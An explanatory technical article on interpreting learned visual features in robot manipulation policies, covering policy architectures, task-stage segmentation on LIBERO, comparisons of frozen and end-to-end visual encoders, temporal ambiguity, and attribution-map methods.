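# Interpreting Learned Visual Features in Robot Manipulation Policies

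## How a manipulation policy uses images, and why its features are hard to read

A robot manipulation policy is a trained network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements of an arm and gripper. Robots controlled by these networks pick up bowls, make beds and insert batteries into remote controls, although no programmer specified what a bowl looks like or how to approach one. The information the network uses to find the bowl is in the numbers its layers compute. Interpreting a policy's visual features means working out what those numbers represent, when they change during a task, and whether the robot's movements depend on them.

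The practical reason for interpreting learned policies is to understand their failures. Engineers can inspect the explicit models of geometry and motion that a conventional robot runs on. A learned policy offers nothing comparable, so people who want to know why it failed mostly watch the video. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts alphabet soup in a basket on command, but puts it on the floor if the basket is moved five centimetres to the left. The video does not show whether the basket's new position was missing from the network's activations or was present but did not affect the movement. Research on such questions is recent. The paper lists six other studies that edit the internal activations of large robot policies, all from 2025 or 2026.

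### From camera frame to gripper command

A policy might, for example, control a single arm with a two-fingered gripper and be instructed to put a bowl on a plate, with both on a table. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is called a rollout. At each step, the policy receives a colour image from each of two cameras. The third-person camera is set apart from the arm and shows the whole scene. The wrist camera is mounted on the arm near the gripper, so the bowl looks larger in its image as the gripper comes down. Many policies also receive proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. These readings give the arm's pose precisely but not the bowl's location.

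The policy's visual encoder turns each image into vectors. A common type cuts the image into square patches and computes one vector for each. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 vectors. When these vectors enter a transformer alongside the vectors for the words of the instruction, they are called image tokens. The transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the other tokens.

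A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that responds to some property of the input or the behaviour. If *h* is the vector for one token at one layer, and *d* is a direction of length one in the same space, the strength of the feature is the dot product *d · h*, which gives one number per token and time step. A researcher can plot that number under the video of a rollout to see when it rises.

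The policy network outputs an action. RT-2, the 2023 Google model that gave vision-language-action models (VLAs) their name, wrote its actions as text. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a typical output for a camera image was "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", where the last seven numbers set the gripper's position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model produced another string. RT-2's smallest version produced about five actions a second, but smooth control needs about fifty. Newer policies therefore produce an action chunk, a short sequence of actions from one call to the network.

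The policy runs in a closed loop, meaning the robot's actions change what the cameras show next. After enough calls to the policy, the gripper has descended, closed, risen, moved to the plate and opened. A small change inside the network at an early step can put the arm in a slightly different place, which changes every later image.

### The policies that researchers study

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, with seven layers and 92,000 parameters, to go from pixels to motor torques. It learned tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. After three convolutional layers, the network reduces each map of visual responses to a single point, the average image position of the response. Three more layers compute the torques from these points and the robot's configuration. The visual half of the network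 outputs a list of image coordinates that a researcher can draw on the picture, which makes it easier to interpret than most later policies.

A design that needs less training computation freezes an encoder already trained on other images and trains only a small action network on the task. In *R3M* (2022), the frozen encoder turns the image into a vector *z*, the robot's joint state supplies a vector *p*, and a two-layer network π learns to minimise ‖*a* − π([*z*, *p*])‖², the squared distance from the demonstrator's action *a*. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) gives typical sizes: 512 numbers for the third-person image, 512 for the wrist image and 9 for the robot's state, 1,033 in all. *PredVLA* (2026) still uses this design, building a policy of under a million parameters on a frozen encoder that had no robot images in its training. Freezing helps interpretation because the encoder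 receives only the picture and never adapts to the task, so a feature in it that follows the task must do so through something visible.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) describes ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy with about 80 million parameters that controls two arms using four cameras. ACT learns its task from scratch and takes no instruction. A convolutional encoder turns each image into a grid of 15 by 20 vectors, so the four images give 1,200 tokens. Two more tokens carry the joint positions and a "style" variable, which is set to zero when the policy runs. The output is a chunk of target positions for 14 joints. ACT can also run at every time step and average the overlapping chunks. Each executed action then depends on several earlier images as well as the current one, which makes it harder to match an action to the activations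 of the same moment.

VLAs start from a network that already handles pictures and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) trains a 7-billion-parameter network on 970,000 robot episodes. Two pretrained encoders process the same image. SigLIP contributes mainly semantic information, and DINOv2 contributes spatial detail. A small projector maps their joined vectors into the input space of the language model Llama 2, which then emits the action token by token. Each of the seven action dimensions has 256 possible values, which replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. The developers found that they had to retrain the encoders along with the rest of the network, and suspected that the pretrained features lacked the fine spatial detail that precise control requires.

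The original OpenVLA has unusually few inputs. It takes one third-person image and an instruction (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), with no earlier frames (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025) and no proprioception (*VLANeXt Family*, 2026). OpenVLA-OFT, a variant from the first of these papers, replaces the original's discrete tokens with continuous actions.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two transformers, each with 18 layers. The backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, which takes the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state written out as text tokens. The action expert, with 300 million parameters, produces a chunk of 50 continuous actions by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over ten steps. The expert uses the backbone's activations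 at each layer but passes no information back to the backbone. A backbone feature therefore cannot depend on the chunk that the expert is generating, though it may well carry the information that determines that chunk. The expert computes new activations at each of the ten refinement steps. The newsletter Construction Physics describes π0.5 as widely used, though no longer its maker's most advanced model. It appeals to interpretability researchers largely because its weights are open, since they need to record and edit activations.

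### LIBERO and the stages of a task

Most of the experiments on these policies run on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how robots learn one task after another, and provides 50 human-operated demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. Three suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but it must choose between two identical bowls that differ only in location. In LIBERO-Object, the robot must move a different object in each task. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same and only the goal changes. The remaining 100 tasks combine these kinds of variation, and the ten longest of them form LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10.

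A LIBERO rollout succeeds when it meets a set of conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate. The success rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is easy to compute but fairly crude, because it does not distinguish a clean grasp from a clumsy one that happened to hold. It can also overstate a policy's ability. OpenVLA-OFT reached 97.1% on the benchmark, yet Grant and colleagues cite tests in which small displacements of the objects reduced the original OpenVLA's success rate to zero.

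To connect features with behaviour, researchers divide a rollout into stages. In the approach stage, the gripper moves toward the object without touching it, and in alignment it moves into position for the grasp. In the grasp, the fingers make contact and close until the hold is stable. In transport, the robot lifts the object and carries it to its destination, and in release it opens the fingers. These boundaries are conventions, and papers draw them differently. *LexiconVLA* (2026) treats the lift as a separate stage, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) combines grasp and lift, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) adds a withdrawal stage at the end.

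The simplest way to mark the stages uses two signals, the gripper's opening and the arm's height. During approach the gripper is open and the arm is high, and during alignment the gripper is still open but the arm is low. The grasp begins when the opening starts to shrink. Transport is when the gripper is closed and the arm is rising or already high, and release is when the opening grows again. Automatic methods rely on similar events. *NS-VLA* (2026) and *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) both split LIBERO demonstrations where the gripper closes and opens.

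The rule does not take the object into account, which matters a good deal later on. If the gripper closes beside the bowl and rises empty, the rule still labels the motion as transport. According to the interface notes in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the gripper command is 1 whether or not the fingers hold anything. The measured finger positions do differ. They fall to nearly zero when the gripper closes on air and stop well short of zero when something is in the way.

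### Four readings of one feature

Suppose that across many rollouts, a feature stays near zero while the arm approaches the bowl, then jumps at about step 60, as the fingers close and the lift is about to begin. Several labels fit these recordings equally well. The feature may encode the presence of an object in the gripper. It may encode the gripper's joint reading, which changes at the same moment, or elapsed time, since the rollouts have similar lengths. It may also encode the coming action, the command to keep the fingers shut and lift. The camera image, the arm's position, the elapsed time and the next movement all change together during an ordinary rollout, so recording more ordinary rollouts won't show which label is right.

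Features are easier to name in language models than in manipulation policies. Jin and colleagues explain that researchers can often name a language-model feature by relating it to words in the vocabulary or by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Robot actions have no such vocabulary, and an action's meaning may become clear only after many further steps. Testing each proposed name also requires a batch of rollouts.

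A policy's architecture somewhat limits what its features can represent. The original OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so its features can track the gripper only through its appearance in the image. It also receives no earlier frames or clock, so its features can track time only through visible signs of progress. In π0.5, the joint state enters the backbone as text, so even a feature in the "vision-language" half of the policy may have little to do with vision.

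*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take the joint-reading interpretation seriously. A closing gripper changes only a few pixels in the image, while its joint reading moves clearly from open to closed. Training reduces error fastest by using the joint reading, so the visual part of the policy learns less. In the paper's tests, policies with both inputs performed 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. In one experiment, the researchers ran an assembly task with a vision-only policy and replaced its actions, for ten time steps at a time, with those of a policy that also had proprioception. The swap did little harm while the arm moved steadily forward, but clear harm when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

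*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) similarly argues that joint readings let a policy memorise training movements instead of using the scene. The effect probably depends on where the readings enter the policy. In *VLANeXt Family*'s experiments, proprioception helped most when it went into the vision-language backbone, and the paper suggests that feeding it straight to the action-producing module makes the policy use images less. If a policy receives joint readings, labelling a feature "object in the gripper" therefore requires evidence that the feature reflects the image and not just those readings.

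Three altered situations help distinguish these interpretations. In the first, the gripper closes on empty air at the usual step. In the second, the experimenter moves the bowl farther away before the rollout begins, so the arm follows it and grasps later than usual. In the third, the experimenter takes the frames just after a normal grasp, paints the bowl out of both images but leaves the gripper visible, and feeds the policy the edited images with the original joint readings.

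| If the feature encodes | Grasp on empty air | Bowl moved, later grasp | Bowl painted out, arm state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object between the fingers | it stays off | it comes on at the later grasp | it goes off |
| the gripper's joint reading | it comes on if it follows closing, and may not if it follows the finger gap | it comes on at the later grasp | it stays on |
| elapsed time | it comes on | it comes on at the old time | it stays on |
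| the coming action | it comes on only if the arm goes on to lift | it comes on before the later lift | it stays on only if the policy still commands a lift |

No single column is conclusive. Moving the bowl can rule out time as an explanation, but little else. The empty grasp separates the object from the act of closing, but the feature could still be responding to the gap between the fingers, which depends on whether the gripper holds anything. Painting out the bowl removes the object without changing that gap, but the edited picture may resemble nothing in the training data, and that alone could turn the feature off.

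The hardest possibility to rule out is that a feature represents the coming action, because the policy computes its action from the image. Every successful rollout includes a moment that helps distinguish a feature for the held object from one for the coming lift. Just before release, the bowl is still between the fingers of the closed gripper, but the next command is to open. The held-object feature should be on at that moment, and the lift feature should be off.

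Moving the object can also reveal that a policy does not follow it. In a test on a physical arm, Grant and colleagues shifted the object 10 to 15 centimetres, then copied activations from an earlier recording into π0.5. The arm went to the recorded position in 50 of 50 trials, and closed its gripper even when nothing was there. Without the copied activations, it went to the object.

Other readings are possible besides these four. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze the arm of MolmoBot, another VLA, in the middle of a reach. They had fitted a classifier to identify the stage of the task from the action expert's activations in ordinary rollouts. When the arm was frozen, the classifier's predictions shifted toward "grasp", and the policy commanded a closed gripper more often. Part of what had looked like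 a representation of the grasp was apparently a response to the arm being still.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have used seven kinds of evidence to study these ambiguities. Comparing visual encoders shows which ones supply the information an action network needs. An attribution map is a heat map that scores how much each image region influences the action. Altering the camera input and rerunning the task tests whether behaviour depends on a particular visible thing.

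Other methods work on the activations. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from them, such as the distance to the bowl. It can show that the quantity is present, but not whether the policy uses it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, and is used to find recurring patterns without choosing a quantity in advance. Switching off or scaling one of these features during a rollout tests whether behaviour depends on it. Copying activations from one scene into another tests whether the arm acts on the scene in front of the camera or the one the activations came from.

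## Inspecting and comparing visual encoders

A policy cannot use information from the camera image that its visual encoder discards, unless another input supplies it. Researchers study encoders either by examining what a single encoder extracts or by training similar policies with different encoders and comparing their success rates. The first approach dates back to the start of end-to-end robot learning, when Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a small network in 2015 that reduced each image to a short list of points that researchers could inspect.

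### Feature points

The last convolutional layer of Levine and colleagues' network computes 32 response maps of 109 by 109 pixels. Each map shows how strongly one learned filter, or channel, responds at every place in the image. Image classifiers usually pool such maps, which keeps the strength of a response and throws away much of its location, since a cat is a cat wherever it sits. An arm needs the location. The network therefore passes each map through a spatial softmax, which converts it into one pair of image coordinates. If *aᵢⱼ* is the channel's activation at pixel (*i*, *j*), the softmax gives that pixel the weight

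*sᵢⱼ* = exp(*aᵢⱼ*) / Σₖₗ exp(*aₖₗ*)

The weights add up to one over the whole map. The channel's feature point is the average pixel position under these weights:

*x̂* = Σᵢⱼ *sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ*,  *ŷ* = Σᵢⱼ *sᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ*

Suppose a map has a single row of three pixels, at *x* = −1, 0 and 1, with activations of 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The feature point is at 0.84 − 0.04 = 0.80, close to the strongest response. If the activations are 3, 0 and 3 instead, the two sides cancel and the point is at 0, where the filter responds least. The point is also at 0 if the filter responds to nothing. A point in the middle of the image can therefore mean one matching object in the middle, two at the sides, or none. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes each feature is always in view and appears only once.

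The points the network learned were mostly easy to recognise. They fell on the target object and the robot's gripper and arm, often at distinctive places such as the left pole of a clothes rack or the left corners of a shape-sorting cube. In the bottle task, they were unaffected by a second bottle in the background that had not been there during training.

Levine and colleagues also saw the points change during training. They first trained the convolutional layers to predict the target's position and orientation from about 1,000 images, then trained the whole network to output motor torques. In the first stage, the spatial softmax had an average error of 1.30 cm, against 2.59 cm when a learned layer replaced the averaging step and 3.71 cm for a more standard network with pooling. After the second stage, more points fell on objects that mattered to the task and fewer on the background. On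 the bottle, the position-trained network had points only along the right edge, while the torque-trained one had points on both sides and one on the cap.

The new points also worked better. In the comparison below, the "fixed" policies kept the feature points from position training, and only their later layers learned the task.

| Task | End-to-end, training positions | Fixed points, training positions | End-to-end, visual distractors | Fixed points, visual distractors |
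|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 88.9% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 87.5% | 40% |
| Toy hammer | 91.1% | 62.2% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Bottle cap | 88.9% | 55.6% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Feature points are among the most readable visual features of any policy, but a point on the bottle shows only where a filter responds, not what the torque layers do with the coordinates. One precaution in the experiment illustrates the difficulty. The robot held the target in its left gripper during training, so the policy could have located the target just as well from the left arm as from the target itself. The researchers covered that arm with cloth to prevent this.

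### What training on actions does to an encoder

The fixed encoder in that experiment had at least learned from pictures of the right objects, but many frozen encoders in later work had not. In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared four of these with encoders trained end to end on each task. One was a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The other three, R3M, MVP and VIP, were designed for robot control and trained largely on video of people handling objects. Wang and colleagues paired each encoder with four kinds of action network on four simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task.

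Every frozen encoder did worse than end-to-end training on every task. The paper reports an average drop of 42%, and its per-task scores average about 0.86 for the end-to-end policies and 0.47 for the frozen ones. VIP, which averaged below 0.15, lowers the frozen average considerably, and the other three frozen encoders average about 0.58. The ImageNet classifier had the best average of the four and nearly matched end-to-end training at picking up a can, with 0.92 against 0.96. Part of the gap may come from how the policies summarised the image rather than from how the encoders were trained, because the end-to-end encoders finished with a spatial softmax while the frozen ones ran as their developers had released them.

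The paper's more interesting experiment tests what an end-to-end encoder has learned, using pairs of tasks that show the robot the same scenes but require different movements. In one pair, the table holds both mugs and boxes of Spam, and one policy learns to reach for the nearest mug while the other learns to reach for a box. If an encoder merely describes the scene, the two policies' encoders should be interchangeable. To test this, Wang and colleagues froze the encoder from the first task, trained a new action network on top of it for the second, and compared the result with a policy trained on the second task from the start.

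Policies did much worse with the borrowed encoders. With a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random numbers, success at assembling nuts fell from 54% to 35%, and success at sorting several objects from 36% to 10%. With a simpler action network, success at assembling nuts fell from 35% to 5%. On a physical arm, the researchers took an encoder from a policy that reached for a ball and used it to train a policy that put the ball in a bucket. The diffusion policy succeeded in all 20 trials with its own encoder and in none with the borrowed one.

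Wang and colleagues conclude that end-to-end encoders take an active part in decision-making. The numbers from the physical test make the support for this look stronger than it is. A reaching demonstration need not show the ball in the air or over the bucket, so the borrowed encoder may never have seen the later stages of the new task. The mug and Spam pair avoids this problem, but the evidence there is a difference in prediction error, not in completed tasks. It seems safe to conclude, more modestly, that an encoder that learns from actions keeps what its own task needs and drops much of the rest.

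Even the modest version affects how a researcher should label features. In an end-to-end encoder, a feature whose activation rises before the lift may have formed because it helps predict the lift. Freezing the encoder rules out that explanation. In the paper's attribution maps, for example, the encoder trained to put the ball in the bucket responded to the bucket only after the robot had picked up the ball, although the bucket was visible throughout.

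### Encoders that separate objects from background

A frozen encoder cannot adapt to the task, so the choice of encoder matters more, and it would help to know in advance which ones will work. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) looked for a property that predicts success when the scene changes. They froze 15 pretrained encoders and trained a two-layer action network on each, using ten demonstrations per task. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, hammering a nail and fitting a ring onto a peg. They trained 60 policies per encoder across the tasks, with different random seeds and camera angles. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine distractors (objects that play no part in the task).

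Encoders designed for manipulation had no advantage in the altered scenes. R3M and VIP did very well under the training conditions, but the best manipulation encoder ranked seventh overall. The success rate of one small version of MVP fell from about 40% to under 7%. Size and quantity of data also explained little. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images, did worse than its predecessor DINO, which learned from 1.2 million.

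Burns and colleagues compared several possible predictors of an encoder's robustness to scene changes. Success in the unchanged scene was an imperfect predictor. For vision transformers, which divide the image into patches, the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier built on the encoder's features was a poor one. A tendency to recognise objects by shape rather than texture correlated with robustness in convolutional networks but not in transformers. The better a transformer's attention separated objects from background, the more robust it tended to be.

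Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much one token draws on another. Many vision transformers add one extra token that collects a summary of the whole image. In the last layer, the weights from this token to the patches form a rough map of what enters the summary. Burns and colleagues averaged the map over the heads, enlarged it to the size of the image, and compared it with hand-labelled outlines of objects in a standard set of photographs. Their measure was the Jaccard index,

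*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where *A* is the set of pixels that the attention map picks out and *B* is the set inside the labelled object. If the map picks out 60 pixels, the object covers 50, and 40 are in both, the index is 40/70, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1. The index had a strong positive correlation with success in the altered scenes, both in the ranking of the encoders and in a straight-line fit. Encoders that scored high on it also kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew.

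The results of a small physical test were consistent with this. Two policies learned to pick up a screwdriver from 50 demonstrations, one starting from MVP and the other from MoCo-v3, a general-purpose encoder with a high segmentation score. After the light and the screwdriver were moved, the MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy could not locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably and more often failed by choosing the wrong place to grip.

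This correlation is useful for choosing an encoder, but it rests on ten vision transformers that differ in many ways. For instance, DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained on cropped, blurred and recoloured images, while MVP was trained without these alterations. Training on altered images could plausibly produce both cleaner segmentation and better tolerance of new lighting, without one causing the other. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than whether the training images had labels.

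The Jaccard index also does not measure which of the encoder's features the action network later uses, because it is computed on everyday photographs before any robot training. Two policies built on the same encoder can depend on quite different features.

### Choosing which patches reach the policy

A later experiment shows how different two such policies can be. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, kept the encoder frozen and changed only the step that summarises its output. A policy usually receives a single vector for the whole image, and that vector also describes things the task doesn't need, such as the texture of the tabletop. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the patches and let the policy learn the weights. If *F* is a matrix with one row per patch, the summary is

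softmax( *q* (*F W*ₖ)ᵀ / √*d* ) *F W*ᵥ

Here the query *q* is a learned vector. The matrix *W*ₖ converts each patch into a vector of length *d*, and the dot product of that vector with the query is the patch's score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and *W*ᵥ converts the patches into the vectors that the policy averages using those weights. A patch of bare table with a low score adds almost nothing to the average, whatever its texture. Training adjusts the query and the two matrices to reduce the error in the predicted actions, so nobody has to label the relevant objects.

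The researchers tested 14 frozen encoders on ten tasks in Meta-World, one of the simulated environments Burns and colleagues used. In unchanged scenes, the learned weighting made little difference, raising the average success rate from 63.1% to 66.4%. Under new lighting and table textures, it tripled the success rate for some encoders and gave the best results for every encoder except R3M and two trained to characterise the image as a whole.

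In the same tests, spatial softmax helped slightly in familiar scenes, but in altered ones it did worse than the plain summary vector for all but three encoders. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that it compresses the whole image without favouring the parts relevant to the task. In Levine and colleagues' network, the filters could adapt until they responded to little besides the bottle. Filters in a frozen encoder can't adapt, so if one responds to bright patterns, a new tablecloth can shift the image position that spatial softmax computes from it.

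The benefit of learned weighting was clearest on a physical arm that learned to put a small blue box in a tin can. The standard policy and the learned-weighting policy used the same frozen encoder, DINOv3, and the same 60 demonstrations. Each trial earned half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. On a clear table, the standard policy scored 87.5% and the learned-weighting policy 85%. With up to seven household items scattered around, the standard policy fell to 17.5%, while the learned-weighting policy scored 75%. In a smaller test of pushing an object across a table, the standard policy scored 0% in altered scenes and the learned-weighting policy 100%.

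Since the encoder was identical, its properties cannot explain the difference. The ordinary success rate did not predict it either. Both policies had enough information to find the box, but one also depended on the rest of the table.

Tsagkas and colleagues then looked at where the attention went, using a separate segmentation model to outline the robot and the objects it handled. Among the vision transformers, success in altered scenes had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of attention inside these outlines and −0.87 with how widely the attention was spread. These figures come from demonstrations of the tasks themselves, so they are closer to what the policy takes in than the measurements by Burns and colleagues, which used ordinary photographs. But they are averages over whole demonstrations, so a policy that attends to the bowl during the approach and the plate during transport could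 get the same score as one that attends to both throughout.

### When two stages look alike

None of these measures covers time, and two stages of a task can produce nearly identical images. The arm passes through the same positions when the gripper descends towards a cube and when it rises holding the cube. The main visible difference is the cube's height, and the cube occupies a small part of the image. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Temporal Trap* that pretrained encoders fail to distinguish such moments, and that common remedies, such as giving the policy several recent frames, are not enough.

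The consequences follow from the squared error that many policies on frozen encoders learn to minimise. Suppose the encoder gives the same vector for a frame of the descent, where the demonstrator's vertical command was −1, and a frame of the ascent, where it was +1. The policy must give one answer *a* for both, and its error is

(*a* + 1)² + (*a* − 1)² = 2*a*² + 2

which is smallest at *a* = 0. The best available policy stops in mid-air. A policy that generates actions by flow matching, as π0.5 does, could produce either movement instead of the average, but the image would give it no basis for choosing. The gripper's own reading could settle the matter, since the fingers are open on the way down and closed on the way up, but then the policy could learn the task without representing the held cube at all.

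Tsagkas and colleagues examined the problem in a bin-picking task. They reduced each encoder's output to two dimensions and plotted the frames of one demonstration. For all 14 encoders, frames from the descent lay close to frames from the ascent, and frames from the pause for the grasp formed a tight cluster because only the fingers were moving. The policies' success rates ranged from 27% to 57%. The researchers suggest that the outputs are so similar because encoders trained for recognition learn to give much the same output when an image changes slightly. This is useful in ordinary computer vision, but a closing gripper also changes the image only slightly.

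To measure the effect, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each encoder's outputs for consecutive frames. This similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, averaged between 0.92 and 1.00 depending on the encoder. Encoders with more similar outputs tended to produce less successful policies, with a correlation of −0.58 among vision transformers and −0.53 among convolutional networks. The correlation reached −0.98 among convolutional networks whose training had no temporal component, but there were only four of these. The similarity between all pairs of frames in a demonstration, which would pick up the descent and ascent, correlated more weakly with success, at about −0.4. Across all 14 encoders, policies also tended to succeed more often when a small network could predict task progress from the features more accurately. The correlation between prediction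 error and success rate was −0.63.

These correlations have the same weakness as those for segmentation, so it helps that the researchers also supplied the missing cue and retrained the policies. They encoded the current time step as 64 values, using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and added these to the policy's input, leaving the encoders unchanged. Success rose by about 7 percentage points on average over ten tasks, and by 16.4 points in bin picking. Adding the features of the three latest frames and the differences between them raised success by only about 2 points on average, although it made successive inputs much less alike.

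Adding the clock also improved encoders trained on video, R3M by 7.8 points and VIP by 14.5. Video training had evidently not made their features encode progress reliably. *DynaFLIP* tries to address this more directly by training an image encoder on images paired with language and the scene's 3D motion.

The results for individual tasks complicate the argument for a time signal. In Pick and Place, where the arm also moves down and then up, the time signal lowered success by 3 points, while recent frames raised it by 15.3. The policy may have needed information about the arm's direction of motion more than about elapsed time, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Temporal information includes at least these two cues, and an encoder can lack either one.

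A step counter is also a poor substitute for seeing progress, because even in the scripted Meta-World demonstrations, frames with the same step number can show different points in the task. Tsagkas and colleagues offer the counter as a research baseline, not a practical solution, and note that a policy may struggle from a cold start. A slipped grasp would cause similar trouble. If the cube falls at step 60, the counter keeps advancing, and the policy, with its gripper empty, receives the step numbers that accompanied the lift in every demonstration.

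## Attribution maps: which image regions influence the action

A frozen encoder's features can include both the table's texture and the bowl's position, and the action network can learn to depend on either. Attribution maps help identify which it uses by scoring how much each image region influences the action. If the policy works as intended, the map should highlight the bowl as the robot reaches for it and the plate as the robot carries the bowl to it.

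Attribution methods define "influence" differently, so two maps of the same frame can disagree without either being wrong. Most of these methods come from image classification, where the network outputs a label such as "bird" rather than a movement.

### Four ways to score a region

Suppose for now that the output is a single number *S*, the gripper command. A gradient map scores each pixel *xᵢ* by

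∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*

which is the rate at which *S* changes when the pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the score of every pixel. Because the method considers only tiny changes, it can miss an influence once the output has levelled off. Suppose the policy computes an internal value *u* and turns it into the command 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), where 1 means closed. With the bowl in view, *u* is 6, the command is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025, so the map shows almost nothing on the bowl. Yet removing the bowl might lower *u* to −2 and the command to 0.12, which would open the gripper.

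Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *x̄*, such as a black frame, to the real one:

(*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

If the baseline is the same scene without the bowl, the path crosses the steep part of the curve, and integrated gradients divides the whole rise from 0.12 to 0.998 among the bowl's pixels. A variant that needs less computation multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

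Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If *Aᵏ* is the response map of channel *k*, with *Z* positions, the channel's weight and the final map are

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S* / ∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*,  map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ *Aᵏ* )

A channel gets a large weight if stronger responses in it would raise *S*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only the regions that raise *S*. The map has one score per cell of the layer, which makes it too coarse to outline an object.

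Relevance propagation treats *S* as a quantity to divide among the inputs. Starting from the output, it goes back one layer at a time and splits each unit's relevance *Rⱼ* among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If *zᵢⱼ* is the value of unit *i* times its weight into unit *j*, a common rule counts only the positive contributions:

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ ( *z⁺ᵢⱼ* / Σᵢ′ *z⁺ᵢ′ⱼ* ) *Rⱼ*

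A unit with relevance 10 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 passes back 7.5 and 2.5.

Patch perturbation needs no access to the network's interior. The researcher blurs or covers one patch, runs the policy again and measures how far the action moves:

*Dᵢ* = ‖ π(*x* with patch *i* blurred) − π(*x*) ‖²

Blurring one image patch at a time and measuring the change in the action comes closest to the everyday meaning of influence, but it requires one policy call per patch. It can also miss regions the policy relies on. If both cameras show the bowl, blurring it in one image may not change the action, even though the policy would fail if the bowl were blurred in both.

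### Why attention weight is not influence

The attention weights in transformer-based policies seem to show which image regions influence the action, without a separate attribution method. A common way to turn them into a map is to average the weights over the heads, then sum the attention each image patch receives from all the others.

The attention weight measures how much of a patch's vector enters a sum, but it doesn't show what the vector contains or whether later layers use it. Suppose a summary token gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.8 and a patch of bowl 0.2, and the action is a fixed linear readout of the summary. If the readout of the wall's vector is 0 and that of the bowl's vector is 5, the action is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the wall contributes nothing despite having four times the bowl's weight. Also, by the last layers, tokens have exchanged so much information that the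 vector at a wall position may describe the bowl.

What an attention map can show also depends on where its weights come from. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extracted an attention map from π0.5 using the final layer of its visual encoder, which processes the image before it is combined with the instruction. The map for a given frame is therefore the same whether the instruction is "pick up the bowl" or "pick up the mug", regardless of what the arm does next.

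### From a class label to a robot command

For a classifier, the obvious choice of *S* is the score of the class in question. A policy may output seven joint commands and a gripper command for every step of an action chunk, so researchers must choose what to attribute. Summing the outputs is easiest, but opposite effects cancel. If a patch raises one joint command by 2 and lowers another by 2, its score is zero even though it changes the arm's motion. The ReLU in Grad-CAM causes a similar problem because it removes negative evidence. Negative evidence for "bird" is often of little interest, but if *S* is motion to the right, a negative value means motion to the left, and the map omits every region responsible for it.

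In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) adapted relevance propagation to torques, which can be positive or negative. They made negative outputs positive by flipping the signs of the weights that lead to them, so relevance from opposing torques no longer cancels in the layer they share. They also weighted each joint by how far its torque moves the end of the arm, since a torque at the shoulder moves everything beyond it.

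When researchers compare two runs of a policy that generates actions from random numbers, such as π0.5, they must also start both runs from the same random numbers. Otherwise, part of the difference between the actions will come from the random numbers instead of the image.

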